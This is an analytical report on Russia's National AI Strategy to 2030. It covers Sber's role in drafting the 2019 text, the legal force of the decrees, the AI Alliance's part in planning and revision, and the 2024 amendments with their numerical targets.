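# Who Drafted and Who Runs Russia's National AI Strategy to 2030

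## What the Strategy is and how it is meant to work

Sber, Russia's largest bank, prepared the first draft of the country's national AI strategy, and President Vladimir Putin approved the final text on 10 October 2019. Several bodies run it. A cabinet commission coordinates the work, ministries manage the programmes and the budget, and an association of AI companies that includes Sber has a formal role in planning and revision. In February 2026 the president added a presidential commission.

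The National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 (the Strategy) is an annex to a short order, Presidential Decree No. 490 (Decree 490), *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). Putin changed both the decree and the Strategy in February 2024 through Decree 124, which contained around 40 pages of amendments and additions, according to TASS, the state news agency.

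### What a presidential decree can compel

Under Article 90 of Russia's constitution, as amended in 2020 (Council of Europe, 2021), presidential decrees bind everyone in the country, but they rank below federal laws and may not contradict them. The cabinet must issue whatever acts a decree requires and see that they take effect. The president may cancel a cabinet act that conflicts with a decree.

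A presidential decree cannot fund the Strategy by itself. The cabinet drafts the federal budget, but only parliament can pass it. In Decree 490, Putin ordered the government to provide for the Strategy in its draft budgets for 2020–2030, which is about as far as a decree can go on funding. A decree also cannot override an existing law, so new rules on personal data, for example, would need an act of parliament wherever they conflicted with one.

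A strategy is less strictly binding than the decree that approves it. Russia has had a law on state planning documents, No. 172-FZ, since 2014. It covers goal setting, forecasting, planning and programming, according to FAOLEX's *Federal Law No. 172-FZ "On strategic planning"*, an abstract in a United Nations legal database. The federal register holds about 57,000 such documents, according to *Акты стратегического планирования* (Mamyasheva, 2023), a law dissertation on their legal nature. Lawyers still disagree about how to classify them, and Mamyasheva considers them mixed acts. Much of a typical strategy only describes a situation. Other passages set goals, principles and definitions that guide the people who write rules later, and a few order a named body to take a specific action.

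The AI Strategy fits this account well. Its second chapter describes the world market, its third lists principles, and paragraphs 53, 56 and 59 assign tasks to identifiable bodies. Only those tasks work like instructions that a body can fail to carry out, and neither the decree nor the Strategy sets a penalty for failing.

Russian courts have wavered over how much legal weight such texts carry. In 1995 the Constitutional Court declined to review the military doctrine, which a presidential decree had adopted, on the ground that it contained no binding rules. Eight judges wrote separate opinions, and one of them, V. O. Luchin, argued that approval by presidential decree makes any such document an official and generally binding act. Courts have since cited strategies when interpreting ordinary law. Mamyasheva describes a case in which two courts upheld the seizure of a farmer's land for gold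 mining, partly because national strategies treat gold as important. A higher court overturned their rulings in 2022, reasoning that a list of national priorities does not prove that the state needs a particular plot. By that reasoning, a company would probably be unable to claim data or a subsidy based on the AI Strategy alone.

The Strategy is labelled a "national development strategy", one of the types of document that, according to Mamyasheva, officials approve although the 2014 law does not name them. Its force therefore comes mainly from the decree.

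Neznamov, a Sber executive who co-developed the Strategy, took a similar view in *Legal Aspects of the Implementation of the National Strategy* (2019), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He grouped Russia with China and France as countries that rely mainly on planning documents and give minimal weight to directly applicable rules. He pointed out that the Strategy's definition of AI (roughly, technology that imitates human cognitive functions and gets results at least comparable to a person's on specific tasks) applies only to the Strategy itself, but he expected the Strategy's principles to influence later legislation.

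### The president, the cabinet and the state's companies

The president has authority over the cabinet but is not a member of it. He sets the basic direction of policy, appoints the prime minister after the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approves the choice, and can dismiss the whole government. The 2020 constitutional amendments gave him explicit "overall direction" of the government's work. His staff, the Presidential Administration, is separate from the cabinet. The cabinet exercises executive power from day to day, and the prime minister is personally responsible for how it does so.

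The president picks the ministers for defence, foreign affairs, justice and the security services after consulting the upper house. The prime minister proposes the others to the State Duma, including the two who matter most here, the ministers for economic development and digital development.

Outsiders have had trouble telling which of those two ministries leads on AI. *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a notice on the Ministry of Economic Development's website, says the government made the ministry responsible for preparing the main AI programme. The OECD's *National Strategy for AI Development*, a database entry last updated in November 2023, lists the Ministry of Digital Development and the government as a whole. Both can be right, since responsibility for a programme is narrower than responsibility for the Strategy.

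State-controlled companies are outside this chain of command. The government administers federal property, so it steers them mostly as a shareholder. Paragraph 3 of the Strategy has a weaker influence on them, making the Strategy the basis for the AI content of their planning documents. Mamyasheva reads the law as leaving open whether these documents count as strategic planning acts.

The ownership of Sber, the company that matters most for the Strategy, changed soon after the decree. The central bank held 50% plus one share when Putin signed Decree 490, and still did in February 2020, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Tap Rainy Day Fund to Buy Central Bank's Stake* (2020). The central bank also supervises Russia's banks, and Finance Minister Anton Siluanov argued that selling the stake would remove potential conflicts of interest. TASS's *Government acquires Sberbank shares from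 Central Bank for $29 bln* (2020) reports that on 10 April 2020 the government bought ordinary shares equal to half of all Sber's shares for 2.139 trillion roubles ($29 billion). The money came from the National Wealth Fund, the state's reserve of oil income. Sberbank (2020) put the new stake at 52.32% of the votes, with the central bank keeping a single share. An undated profile by UNEP FI, a United Nations partnership with the finance industry, gives the Finance Ministry 50% plus one voting share.

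The bank that drafted the Strategy belonged at the time to an institution with constitutional independence in monetary policy. Within six months of the decree, the bank had passed to a cabinet ministry.

Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, already knew the cabinet well, having been minister of economic development and trade from 2000 to 2007 before moving to the bank. The successor to his old ministry took on the AI programme in 2019.

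### Goals and objectives

Paragraph 23 of the 2019 text sets the broad goals of a better quality of life, national security and the rule of law, and an economy that stays competitive, with leading positions in AI worldwide. Paragraph 24 divides the work into six objectives, and later paragraphs set targets for most of them for 2024 and 2030.

| Objective | By 2024 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Marked growth in papers, citations, registered inventions and their practical use | No separate target |
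| Software | Russian-led open-source AI libraries in wide use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the global market |
| Data | Datasets on public platforms, prepared by common methods and open to Russian organisations | Enough published data for all urgent AI tasks |
| Hardware | High-performance data centres; Russian processors equal to foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency | Those processors in wide use at home and abroad; data centres built on them |
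| Skills and public awareness | Many more people with AI expertise | World-class degree programmes and no shortage of specialists |
| Regulation | The legal conditions that the Strategy's other aims need | A flexible system that protects the public and encourages development |

None of these targets is quantified. The hardware target is the most ambitious, allowing about five years to match the world's best chips. The regulation objective is fairly permissive. The Strategy warns that excessive rules could slow AI down considerably (paragraph 48), and calls for easier access to data, simpler testing and legal permission for AI systems to make some decisions on their own, except where these might infringe people's rights (paragraph 49).

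The Strategy sets out seven principles that anyone carrying it out must follow. Two directly affect companies. Technological sovereignty means that Russia should be self-sufficient in AI to the necessary degree and should mainly use domestic technology. Support for competition prohibits actions that restrict competition between Russian AI organisations, which is relevant because a state-controlled bank prepared the draft.

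### How the 2019 text divides the work

The President's first instructions, in the decree itself, gave the government until 15 December 2019, a little over two months, to amend the national programme "Digital Economy" and approve a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" within it. The decree also requires a yearly report to the President on the Strategy's progress, but does not require that the report be published.

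The Russian government usually funds a policy through a federal project, a budgeted programme with targets and a named manager that normally forms part of a larger national programme. The government funds part of the Strategy through the AI project, and the rest depends on other programmes and on companies. The Ministry of Economic Development described a draft of the project that covered all six objectives and added two more, raising demand for AI products and promoting the AI community. The ministry expected approval in December 2019, but the national AI portal's page *National strategy* dates the approval to a later year.

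The Strategy's last chapter, paragraphs 52 to 59, sets out the standing arrangements. Paragraph 52 lists those who are to carry out the Strategy: federal, regional and local authorities, the state academies of sciences, universities, research foundations, non-governmental organisations, business and state-controlled companies. This broad list assigns no particular duty to any of them, which makes the coordinators more important.

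The Strategy provides for two coordinators. Paragraph 53 makes a cabinet-level body, the Government Commission on Digital Development (its official name is longer), the coordinator for all participants. In November 2019 the government set up an AI subcommission within it, co-chaired by the economy minister and Gref, according to the ministry's notice. Paragraph 54 calls for an association of organisations that develop and introduce AI to coordinate the business community and the scientific organisations involved. The Russian original, the President of the Russian Federation's *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), uses the word *obyedinenie*, which can mean anything from an informal grouping to a registered union, and does not name a founder. Sber and other large companies formed the AI Alliance to fill this role.

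Paragraph 55 lists sources of funding but gives no sums. Money may come from public budgets at every level, the state's off-budget funds, development institutions, state-controlled companies and private investors. Sber is therefore a possible funder as well as a participant. Draft resolutions of January 2021 set aside about $217 million in budget money for AI over 2021–2023, according to CSET (2022), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Russian policy papers. The economy ministry planned to pass the money to several non-profit organisations, which would fund small AI firms, among other things.

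The numbers missing from the Strategy were to come from the action plan in paragraph 56. The government has to write and approve this plan with the association's participation. It must contain:

- a list of indicators, including those that the Strategy describes only in words, and a method for calculating each;
- target values for 2024 and 2030;
- the measures that are supposed to achieve them;
- the risks, and ways of reducing them.

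This makes the plan far more important than its place near the end of the document suggests. Whoever writes it decides what counts as "a significant increase" in AI papers. Under the same paragraph, the government, again with the association, is to coordinate and monitor the work. Writing the plan was still on the ministry's list of tasks for 2020.

Paragraph 57 provides for research that forecasts how AI will develop and what social and ethical effects it may have, and obliges decision-makers to take the results into account. Paragraph 58 brings in an existing instrument of Russia's science policy, large research programmes that run from basic science to a finished product.

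Under paragraph 59, the president is to amend the Strategy every three years, based on proposals that the government prepares with the association's participation. The government and the association also write a joint report on the monitoring results and the proposed changes.

Industry thus has a formal role in amending the document that governs it. Companies that develop AI help choose the indicators, monitor progress against them and propose what the next version should contain. Paragraph 52 lists non-governmental organisations as participants in the work, but they have no comparable role in revising the text. Not all Russian strategies give companies this role. Mamyasheva quotes the equivalent clause of the Economic Security Strategy, under which the government proposes changes every six years with the participation of the Security Council, a state body that the president heads. The AI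 Strategy gives the Security Council's role to an association of companies.

There are good reasons to consult the firms that build the technology, and the association's power is limited. It participates, but the government prepares the proposals and the president decides. The text gives it no veto and no procedure for resolving a disagreement with the ministries. The first three-year revision, counted from October 2019, was due in October 2022, but Putin did not sign Decree 124 until sixteen months later.

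## How Sber prepared the 2019 draft and how the AI Alliance was formed

Sber's role in the Strategy dates from an instruction Putin gave in January 2019. After a meeting of the supervisory board of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a government agency, he told the government to work out "approaches to the national strategy" with Sberbank and other interested organisations, and to send him proposals by 25 February. Samuel Bendett, an American researcher on Russian technology, quotes the instruction from TASS in *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy* (2019), one of his several articles on the drafting. Sber is the only company named in the quoted instruction.

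### From instruction to signature

In 2018, before Sber's draft, the Defence Ministry, the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Advanced Research Foundation (a rough counterpart of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency) drew up a ten-point AI plan, according to Bendett's *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15* (2019). The plan, which had no official status, included a national AI centre, technical standards and the use of AI in wargames. Sber's draft appears to have followed it, according to Bendett's *Sneak Preview* (2019), the fullest English account of that draft. The signed text no longer included defence uses, an omission that CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019) treats as significant.

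On 27 February Putin ordered a complete strategy by 15 June. It is less clear when Sber took over the writing. Bendett says Putin gave the bank the order in May, but the Russian news report he links to, about a strategy written for Putin, is dated 22 May, so Sber had probably started well before then.

Putin held a meeting on AI on 30 May at School 21, a Moscow coding school that the state and Sber had set up together. Gref and Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov were to be the keynote speakers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Raises $2Bln for Investment in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Much of what Putin asked for later appeared in the Strategy, including retraining, flexible legislation and "technological sovereignty" (Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) has the fullest summary). Akimov said a federal AI project would cost up to 90 billion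 roubles ($1.3 billion) over six years, according to TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019).

Sber's draft went to Putin for review over the summer, and he signed the decree on 10 October, nearly four months after the June deadline. Neither Bendett nor the Ministry of Economic Development describes what officials changed in the draft before he signed. The ministry lists the "formulation and approval" of the Strategy among its completed tasks for 2019. This is compatible with Sber having written the first draft, since a ministry would normally have had to steer such a text through the government.

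Even less is on record about individuals. At Sber, Neznamov, the executive who wrote about the Strategy's legal force, was a co-developer. In the government, the main figures were Akimov, Economy Minister Maxim Oreshkin and his deputy Oksana Tarasenko. Tarasenko presented the Strategy in public and, according to investinregions.ru, later said that Russia had studied other countries' strategies before completing its own. In her slides for an expert panel in October 2019, she credited a wider group of "leaders in the field of artificial intelligence" with an active part in writing the Strategy, so other companies probably contributed.

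The claim that Sber prepared the draft is well supported, but these sources do not show that Gref himself wrote or edited the text. He spoke for the project and took on official roles in carrying it out.

### What changed between the draft and the decree

Bendett worked from Russian press coverage of the summer draft, so the draft may have included proposals he doesn't mention. Comparing his account with the text the president signed is therefore more reliable for identifying proposals that were dropped than ones that were added.

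| Subject | Summer draft, according to Bendett | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | New tax incentives; tools for public-private partnerships | Joint investment and targeted financial support; no tax incentives |
| Liability | Rules dividing responsibility for damage among owners, developers and data suppliers | No such rules |
| Personal data | Tools for citizens to manage and anonymise their own data | Protection of personal data; easier access to anonymised data for developers |
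| Schools | At least half of schools to tailor teaching with AI | Tailored teaching as a possible use, with no target |
| Specialists | Free second master's degree; incomes comparable to those in the top ten countries | World-class degree programmes; "competitive" pay |
| Health | A national data biobank | Medical datasets on public platforms; no biobank |
| Chips | Faster, more efficient processors; subsidies for prototypes | Much the same, with parity with foreign chips by 2024 |

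The draft's broad direction survived. Most of the provisions that were removed would have required budget spending or committed someone to a numerical target. That is roughly what one would expect after finance officials and several ministries had reviewed a company's proposals, though no source confirms that this is how it happened.

Sber's own draft contained liability rules that could have made AI developers, including Sber, pay for damage their systems caused. Whoever later removed these rules, their inclusion counts against the idea that the bank wrote only what suited it.

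One change favoured industry. Bendett found the draft "largely mute" on the private sector's role, but the signed text gives an association of AI organisations a part in planning, monitoring and revision. If his description was accurate, the association's role may have been added late.

Researchers at the Academy of Sciences had complained that the draft defined artificial intelligence incorrectly and left "data exchange" unclear. The signed text defines twelve terms, but data exchange is not one of them. It is unclear whether anyone rewrote the definition of AI in response.

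### The agreements with Sber and the investment fund

The government made Sber a formal partner before the Strategy was adopted. Order No. 1484-r of 8 July 2019 concerns an agreement of intent between the government and Sber on developing AI as a "high-tech field". According to the Ministry of Economic Development, Sber was to prepare a roadmap for that field under the agreement, and the government was to approve it. Sber was thus responsible for the first draft of both the roadmap and the national strategy.

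Putin attended a ceremony on 10 July at which the government exchanged such agreements with large companies, each for a different technology. He promised partner companies "all necessary assistance and support", meaning financial and tax instruments and flexible experimental rules, and said he expected technological, professional and financial leadership in return (Interfax's *Putin pledges state support for firms focused on high tech* (2019)). TASS reported that the roadmaps were to include targets for infrastructure and for the production and sale of goods based on domestic technology.

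The parallel agreement, under Order No. 1964-r of 3 September 2019, was with the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a state fund that invests alongside foreign partners. RDIF was to help bring investment into Russian AI companies. It had announced in May that it had raised $2 billion for this from sovereign funds and corporations in the Middle East and Asia, and had narrowed 100 Russian AI projects to 20 that were in negotiation.

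The roadmap was to combine the results of the federal project with the measures that Sber and RDIF took, and the economy ministry was to coordinate the work. Tarasenko's slides describe the federal project as state funding for state activities, and the two agreements as private funding for non-state activities. Sber is a state-controlled bank and RDIF is a state fund, so "private" here means only that the money was to come from outside the federal budget.

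The same slides contain an indicative figure for Sber's own AI spending up to 2024, 120–150 billion roubles. For comparison, they put the draft federal project at 111 billion. Sber's total breaks down as follows:

- 75–84 billion for people and skills, a heading that covers staff and training but also SberDevices and other companies in the Sber group;
- 27–39 billion for infrastructure and research, including Sber's AI laboratory and its cloud business, SberCloud;
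- 18–27 billion for "culture and popularisation", such as work with universities, School 21, a platform for schools and the bank's AI Journey conference.

A large technology company would spend most of this on itself anyway. The smallest part benefits universities and schools, and some of that money is for conferences and sponsorship. The figures are from a 2019 plan and don't show what Sber eventually spent.

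### The AI Alliance

Gref announced the AI Alliance on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey. He named six members: Sber, the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft, and RDIF. The economy ministry would supervise the group and Akimov would be its partner in government, according to TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*. The founders signed the agreement the next day, when Putin attended the conference.

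East-West Digital News, citing the business daily Vedomosti, reported that the AI Alliance would not be a legal entity, would admit companies of any size and did not intend to ask for budget money. Members would contribute their own resources to joint projects. MTS, for example, might supply anonymised data on its 78 million customers. According to Carnegie Endowment (2020), the Alliance was also supposed to lobby for simpler procedures for introducing AI and for a business role in legislation on personal and industrial data.

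The AI Alliance is in practice the association that paragraph 54 required. The Carnegie Endowment describes the Alliance's expected task in almost the same terms as that paragraph, and Putin has since given instructions to both the government and the Alliance. The Alliance met the requirement less well at the start, when its members included no scientific organisation. It later set up a permanent Science Council, which three scientists from the Moscow technical university Skoltech joined.

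The Alliance's membership has widened well beyond technology. Recent lists also include the petrochemical company Sibur, the fertiliser producer Uralchem, the farming group Rusagro, the steelmaker Severstal and the property developer Samolet. T-Technologies, which owns T-Bank and competes directly with Sber in banking, was a member by July 2026. MTS is missing from some later lists, but these are incomplete.

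Sber still holds the top position in the Alliance, whose supervisory board is chaired by Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of the bank's management board, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Members of the AI Alliance are laying* (2026). The Alliance has a supervisory board and a registered address, which suggests that it has become a legal entity since 2019.

The AI Alliance's best-known product is probably the AI ethics code. According to AI Alliance Russia, companies and academics developed the code on the Alliance's platform with support from the economy ministry and the government's Analytical Center, and Sber, Yandex, VK, Gazprom Neft and RDIF were among the first to sign. The Alliance also ranks universities by the quality of their AI teaching, as a result of a presidential order of January 2023. One edition covered 203 universities in 68 regions and ranked HSE University first.

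Putin's requests to the Alliance are the clearest evidence of its role in policy. Interfax's *Putin orders that measures be drafted to support AI projects*, which appears to cover the same January 2023 orders, reports that the Alliance was to propose further support for AI projects and specialists, and ways to give Russian developers access to depersonalised personal data. In November 2023, Putin announced that he would shortly approve a new edition of the Strategy and asked the government, the Alliance and the Academy of Sciences to propose how scientists could get access to supercomputers, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. Paragraph 59 also entitled the Alliance to help prepare that new edition. These reports do not separate the Alliance's proposals from the government's, so its influence on the 2024 text is hard to measure.

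### A competitor as author

Sber can be criticised for helping to write policy for a market in which it sells products. Konstantin Gaaze, a political commentator, made a version of this criticism before Putin signed the strategy. In *How the Kremlin Set Its Sights on Artificial Intelligence*, Gaaze (2019) predicted that Gref would become the country's "AI national commercial director". He argued that the United States and China had made sure no single interest could monopolise AI, while Russia was handing it to Sber and the Kremlin. He wanted a broad public debate before Sber or the Kremlin got access to the data.

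His immediate goal was a test zone in Moscow, which Sber was discussing with the authorities in August 2019 while its draft was under review. Participants would have had privileged legal and tax terms and access to the city's data, for uses such as face recognition and medical diagnostics, according to RUSSOFT's *Moscow city aims to launch experimental platform for AI technologies* (2019). Two months later the signed Strategy called for experimental legal regimes to ease access to data, and Tarasenko's slides listed one in Moscow among the results expected by 2024. The best evidence for the objection is that Sber was seeking a specific benefit from the city while drafting a national policy that favoured such benefits.

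A smaller example in the same slides is a proposal for shared infrastructure for Russian AI, equivalent to Amazon Web Services, with an "AI Cloud" as one component. Sber's spending plan also lists an "AI Cloud", as part of SberCloud. The name is generic, so the match may be a coincidence, but Sber clearly stood to gain if the state wanted a domestic cloud for AI.

FPRI's *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021) argues that the government sidelined Yandex, the country's largest technology company, from national planning because it distrusted the company, and that state-owned firms led instead. This seems somewhat overstated. Yandex helped found the Alliance and so gained a part in later planning, though it had no agreement with the government comparable to Sber's.

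The reply is first that Sber had expertise and money. It was one of the few Russian organisations with a large AI programme, and it planned to spend more on AI than the draft federal project would. Putin argued more generally at the July ceremony that companies account for up to 80% of successful research and development worldwide. CSET criticised the Strategy's vague targets and lack of a budget, but it also thought that state-linked companies would have to do most of the AI development because Russia had so little private investment in the field.

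Sber's expertise was a good reason to consult it but a weaker reason to have it write the first draft, since Yandex and the Academy of Sciences also had expertise. The planned spending was an even weaker reason. Most of it was for Sber's own staff, subsidiaries and infrastructure, which gave the bank a larger stake in the rules but did not make it more neutral about them.

The Strategy's principle of support for competition, set out in paragraph 19, is a narrow test. It is binding only during the Strategy's implementation, so it does not apply to the drafting. It also covers only "actions aimed at the restriction of competition", so an advantage that arises as a side effect would probably be allowed. Paragraph 16 warns that a few dominant companies are raising barriers to competitors on the world market, but the Strategy has no similar warning about the Russian market.

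By that test, nothing described here is a clear breach. The signed text gives Sber no privileges by name, and its measures on data, testing and computing power are in principle open to any Russian developer. The Alliance also admits Sber's rivals. But a large bank with its own cloud and direct access to the president is better placed than a start-up to use such measures. *The Outsider* (Nocetti, 2020) concludes more generally that the Kremlin has valued the flexibility of its system of government more than the competitiveness of Russian industry.

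The case for Sber is weakest after the drafting, when the principle did apply. Gref co-chaired the AI subcommission, whose tasks, according to the Ministry of Economic Development, included helping to carry out the government's agreement with Sber. He was therefore helping to supervise, on the state's behalf, an agreement with his own bank.

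## What the 2024 revision changed

Putin announced a new edition of the Strategy on 24 November 2023, at Sber's AI Journey conference, and signed Decree 124 on 15 February 2024. The 2019 text predated both ChatGPT and the sanctions of 2022, and much of the new material deals with one or the other. He also added numerical targets, which the Strategy had mostly lacked.

### How Putin reopened the text

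In September 2023 the Kremlin published an instruction from Putin to fund AI research every year from the federal budget, including work on large language models, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders State Support for AI as Race Heats Up* (2023). In November he cited the "swift growth in technologies" as the reason for the new edition and promised broader research on generative AI, Interfax reported. He also gave a political reason, that the West must not gain a monopoly in AI, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's “AI monopoly”*.

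Putin acted on the speech before the decree came out. On 18 January 2024 the Kremlin published his instructions to develop large generative models for key economic sectors, with a mechanism for companies in those sectors to use them (TASS's *Putin instructs to develop big generative AI models for economy* has the wording).

It is harder to establish who wrote the amendments than who wrote the original. Under the Strategy's three-year revision rule, the government had to prepare proposals with the AI Alliance's participation. Within the government, the Ministry of Economic Development was the most likely drafter because it had prepared the main AI programme. But neither Interfax's report on the announcement nor TASS's report on the decree names a ministry or an author. Sber could influence the text at least indirectly, through the Alliance. But neither report mentions an instruction naming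 the bank, like the one of January 2019, so there isn't enough evidence to call the 2024 text another Sber draft.

### The two texts compared

The table compares the 2019 text with the changes described in *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024), a summary of the decree for an AI auditing firm.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Language processing and speech synthesis, but no generative models | New definitions; new models and architectures as a research aim |
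| Computing power | Preferential access for developers and researchers | Discounts for researchers, students and start-ups; measures to raise demand for cloud computing |
| Use of AI | Growing demand as a "mechanism" of development | Wider use across sectors as an objective |
| Safety | A ban on deliberate harm; a duty to reduce risks | "Trusted" AI required where risks exist |
| Planning | The Strategy as a basis for other bodies' AI plans | An instruction to federal agencies to follow it; a recommendation to regional and local governments |
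| Progress | Mostly unquantified goals for 2024 and 2030 | Numerical targets for 2030 |

The most important change for ministries is probably that the use of AI became an objective. The six objectives of 2019 concerned the supply of AI, while demand appeared in paragraphs 26 and 28, as a mechanism and an indicator. Since 2024, a ministry that funds good research but uses little AI itself falls short of one of the Strategy's objectives.

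Some of the changes that commentators listed as new were already at least partly in the 2019 text. DataGuidance's *Russia*, a legal news item, lists "dataset", "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model" and "strong artificial intelligence" among the new definitions. Paragraph 5 of the 2019 text already defined a dataset as data prepared in line with Russian information law and needed for developing AI software. Paragraph 9 described strong AI as able, like a person, to solve varied tasks, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. The 2019 text also made strong AI a goal of basic research, so the 2024 revision at most gave it its own entry in the list of definitions.

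The 2024 revision added the concept of large generative models, defined as AI models that can interpret and create several kinds of data, such as text, images and video, at a level comparable with human intellectual work or above it. The definition has no size threshold. It relies on a comparison with people, much as the Strategy's 2019 definition of AI does, and doesn't specify which people or which tasks. The Strategy's definitions apply only to the Strategy, so this omission matters less than it would if the definition determined who received a subsidy or needed a licence. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in June 2026 that the government had drafted a bill to bring the concept of AI into law and would soon submit it to parliament.

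The research priorities reflect how much the field had changed. In 2019, paragraph 30 directed basic research towards algorithms modelled on biological systems, such as a swarm of bees or an anthill, and towards systems that teach themselves and break complex problems into parts. In his November speech, Putin put generative AI and large language models first. The other research measures in Werner's summary are more conventional: grants for innovative projects, incentives for corporate research, more interdisciplinary work and quality checks based on publication counts.

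### Computing power

A generative model needs far more computing power than most of the systems that Sber and the government had in mind in 2019. In November 2023, Putin told the government and the Alliance's members that Russia's supercomputer capacity had to grow at least tenfold. The amended Strategy aims to raise it from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflops in 2030, a roughly fourteenfold increase.

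One exaflops is a billion billion calculations a second. The number of chips needed to reach it depends on the precision of the calculations, because AI chips work much faster when they handle numbers with fewer digits. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Putin signed the decree, reaches about 67 trillion calculations a second at the high precision that scientific computing normally requires, so an exaflops takes about 15,000 of them. At the lower precision common in AI training, the H100 reaches nearly 1,000 trillion, so about 1,000 chips are enough. Supercomputer rankings traditionally use the higher precision. By that measure, the target is substantial for Russia but modest compared with the largest AI data centres abroad.

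The H100, an American chip, is a natural yardstick here because Russian planners used it themselves. In late 2023 Digital Economy, a quasi-government organisation, said Russia could build ten new supercomputers with a capacity of 10,000–15,000 graphics processors by 2030, taking the H100 as its reference, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia sets hopes on supercomputers*.

More computing capacity does not help a university laboratory that cannot get time on the machines. In November 2023, Putin asked for ways to give scientists access to supercomputers, and for special benefits for postgraduates, students and schoolchildren working on AI. The discounts in Decree 124 lower the price but do not guarantee anyone time on the machines, which is harder to get than a lower price while capacity is short.

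The government has since approved a supercomputing roadmap, under which it is to set common standards for shared centres and access rules for scientific institutions and key industrial organisations (ATNews' *Russia Approves Roadmap to Expand High-Performance Computing and Supercomputer Infrastructure*). These access rules may help researchers more than the Strategy's general promise, depending on how much priority they give laboratories over industrial customers.

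### Technological sovereignty and sanctions

Technological sovereignty was already one of the Strategy's principles in 2019 (paragraph 19), although it is sometimes attributed to the war in Ukraine. Consistent with that principle, the original text called for rules to keep data from business and research mainly on Russian territory, with priority access for Russian state bodies and organisations (paragraph 39). It also promised state support for domestic processors (paragraph 42).

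The 2024 revision changed the explanation of why Russia needed the strategy. The original blamed the companies that dominated the world market, while the new passages, which TASS quotes, blame governments. The passages cite "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" and attribute a decision to restrict access to AI technologies to unfair competition by those countries. "Unfriendly" is Russia's official term for states that have imposed sanctions on it.

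In Decree 124, the president acknowledged problems including a shortage of computing power, underdeveloped domestic AI and too few skilled people. Werner's summary also lists dependence on imported hardware and low use of AI in government. Russian chips were supposed to have caught up by 2024, the year of the decree. Self-sufficiency was partly an ambition in 2019, when Russia could still buy what it lacked. By 2024, hardware had become harder to buy and was no easier to make.

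The revision's measures on domestic technology are more practical than its language about sanctions. They include support for Russian electronics and telecoms manufacturing, monitoring of supply and demand for computing, and repositories inside Russia for data and AI software. Open-source work carries over from the 2019 text, and the domestic repositories also give developers a fallback if they lose access to foreign ones.

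### The targets for 2030

Most of the figures below come from TASS and *How AI is developing in Russia*, a state-media overview from Gateway to Russia. The 2019 figures come from Deputy Economy Minister Tarasenko's slides. They were indicators for the draft federal project and were never part of the Strategy.

| Measure | Planned in 2019 for 2024 | Level in 2022 | Target for 2030 | Later official figure |
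|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI services a year | 80.1 billion roubles, for goods and services | 12 billion roubles | At least 60 billion roubles | — |
| AI graduates a year | 2,500 | About 3,000 | 15,500 | — |
| Workforce skills | — | — | 80% of employees | — |
| Supercomputer capacity | — | 0.073 exaflops | At least 1 exaflops | — |
| Contribution to GDP | — | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles | Over 1 trillion roubles (May 2024) |

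The revised strategy also aims to raise the share of people who trust AI from 55% to 80%, the share of economic sectors ready to adopt it from 12% to 95%, and investment in AI from 123 billion to 850 billion roubles.

The sales target in the first row appears less ambitious than the economy ministry's earlier plans. In 2019 the ministry expected annual sales of AI goods and services to grow from 2.1 billion roubles in 2018 to 80.1 billion in 2024. The revised Strategy's target for 2030 is 60 billion, about what the ministry had planned for 2023. If the two measures were the same, the president would have delayed the goal by seven years, and inflation would also reduce its real value.

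The 2019 indicator covered goods and services sold at home and abroad, while the 2024 one covers only services in developing and operating AI. A company that sells a camera with built-in face recognition would probably count under the first but not the second. The figures for 2022 vary widely with the definition. The 2019 plan projected sales of 39.4 billion roubles that year and the Strategy's baseline for services is 12 billion, yet Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin put the whole AI market at almost 650 billion, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. His total is more than fifty times the Strategy's baseline. Officials who want to report success and critics who want to report failure can each find a suitable figure, and only a series that uses one definition throughout can settle which of them is right.

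The graduate numbers have a similar problem. The ministry had expected 500 AI graduates in 2022, but the Strategy's baseline for that year is six times as many. Saprykina's slides on AI in higher education list 122 degree programmes developed since 2021 and 4,148 lecturers retrained between 2022 and June 2024. Despite this expansion, a four-year degree begun in 2021 could not have produced a graduate by 2022, so most of the difference probably comes from a broader definition of an AI graduate. The target of 15,500 is still a fivefold increase on the Strategy's baseline.

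Gateway to Russia describes the 80% target as the share of employees using AI in their work, whereas Werner lists it as workforce skills. A skills target would be easier to meet, because someone can be trained to use AI and have no reason to use it.

The GDP target is the most prominent and the least certain. It began as a forecast. In September 2023, five months before the decree, officials were already predicting that AI would add over 11 trillion roubles to GDP by 2030 (*Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln*). In May 2024 Dmitry Chernyshenko, then a candidate for deputy prime minister, said that the economic effect of AI had "already amounted to more than one trillion rubles" (TASS, *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*). His wording suggests a running total, which would make 11.2 trillion far easier to reach than the same sum every year. Either way, someone has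 to estimate what the economy would have produced without AI, and that estimate can vary widely with the method.

The government set the targets before it began collecting better data. In August 2024 it began surveying organisations and public bodies on their use of AI, to provide a basis for calculating the Strategy's indicators, according to HSE University's AI portal. The baselines are for 2022, so if the survey's methods differ from those used for the baselines, some of the progress it shows may come from that difference.

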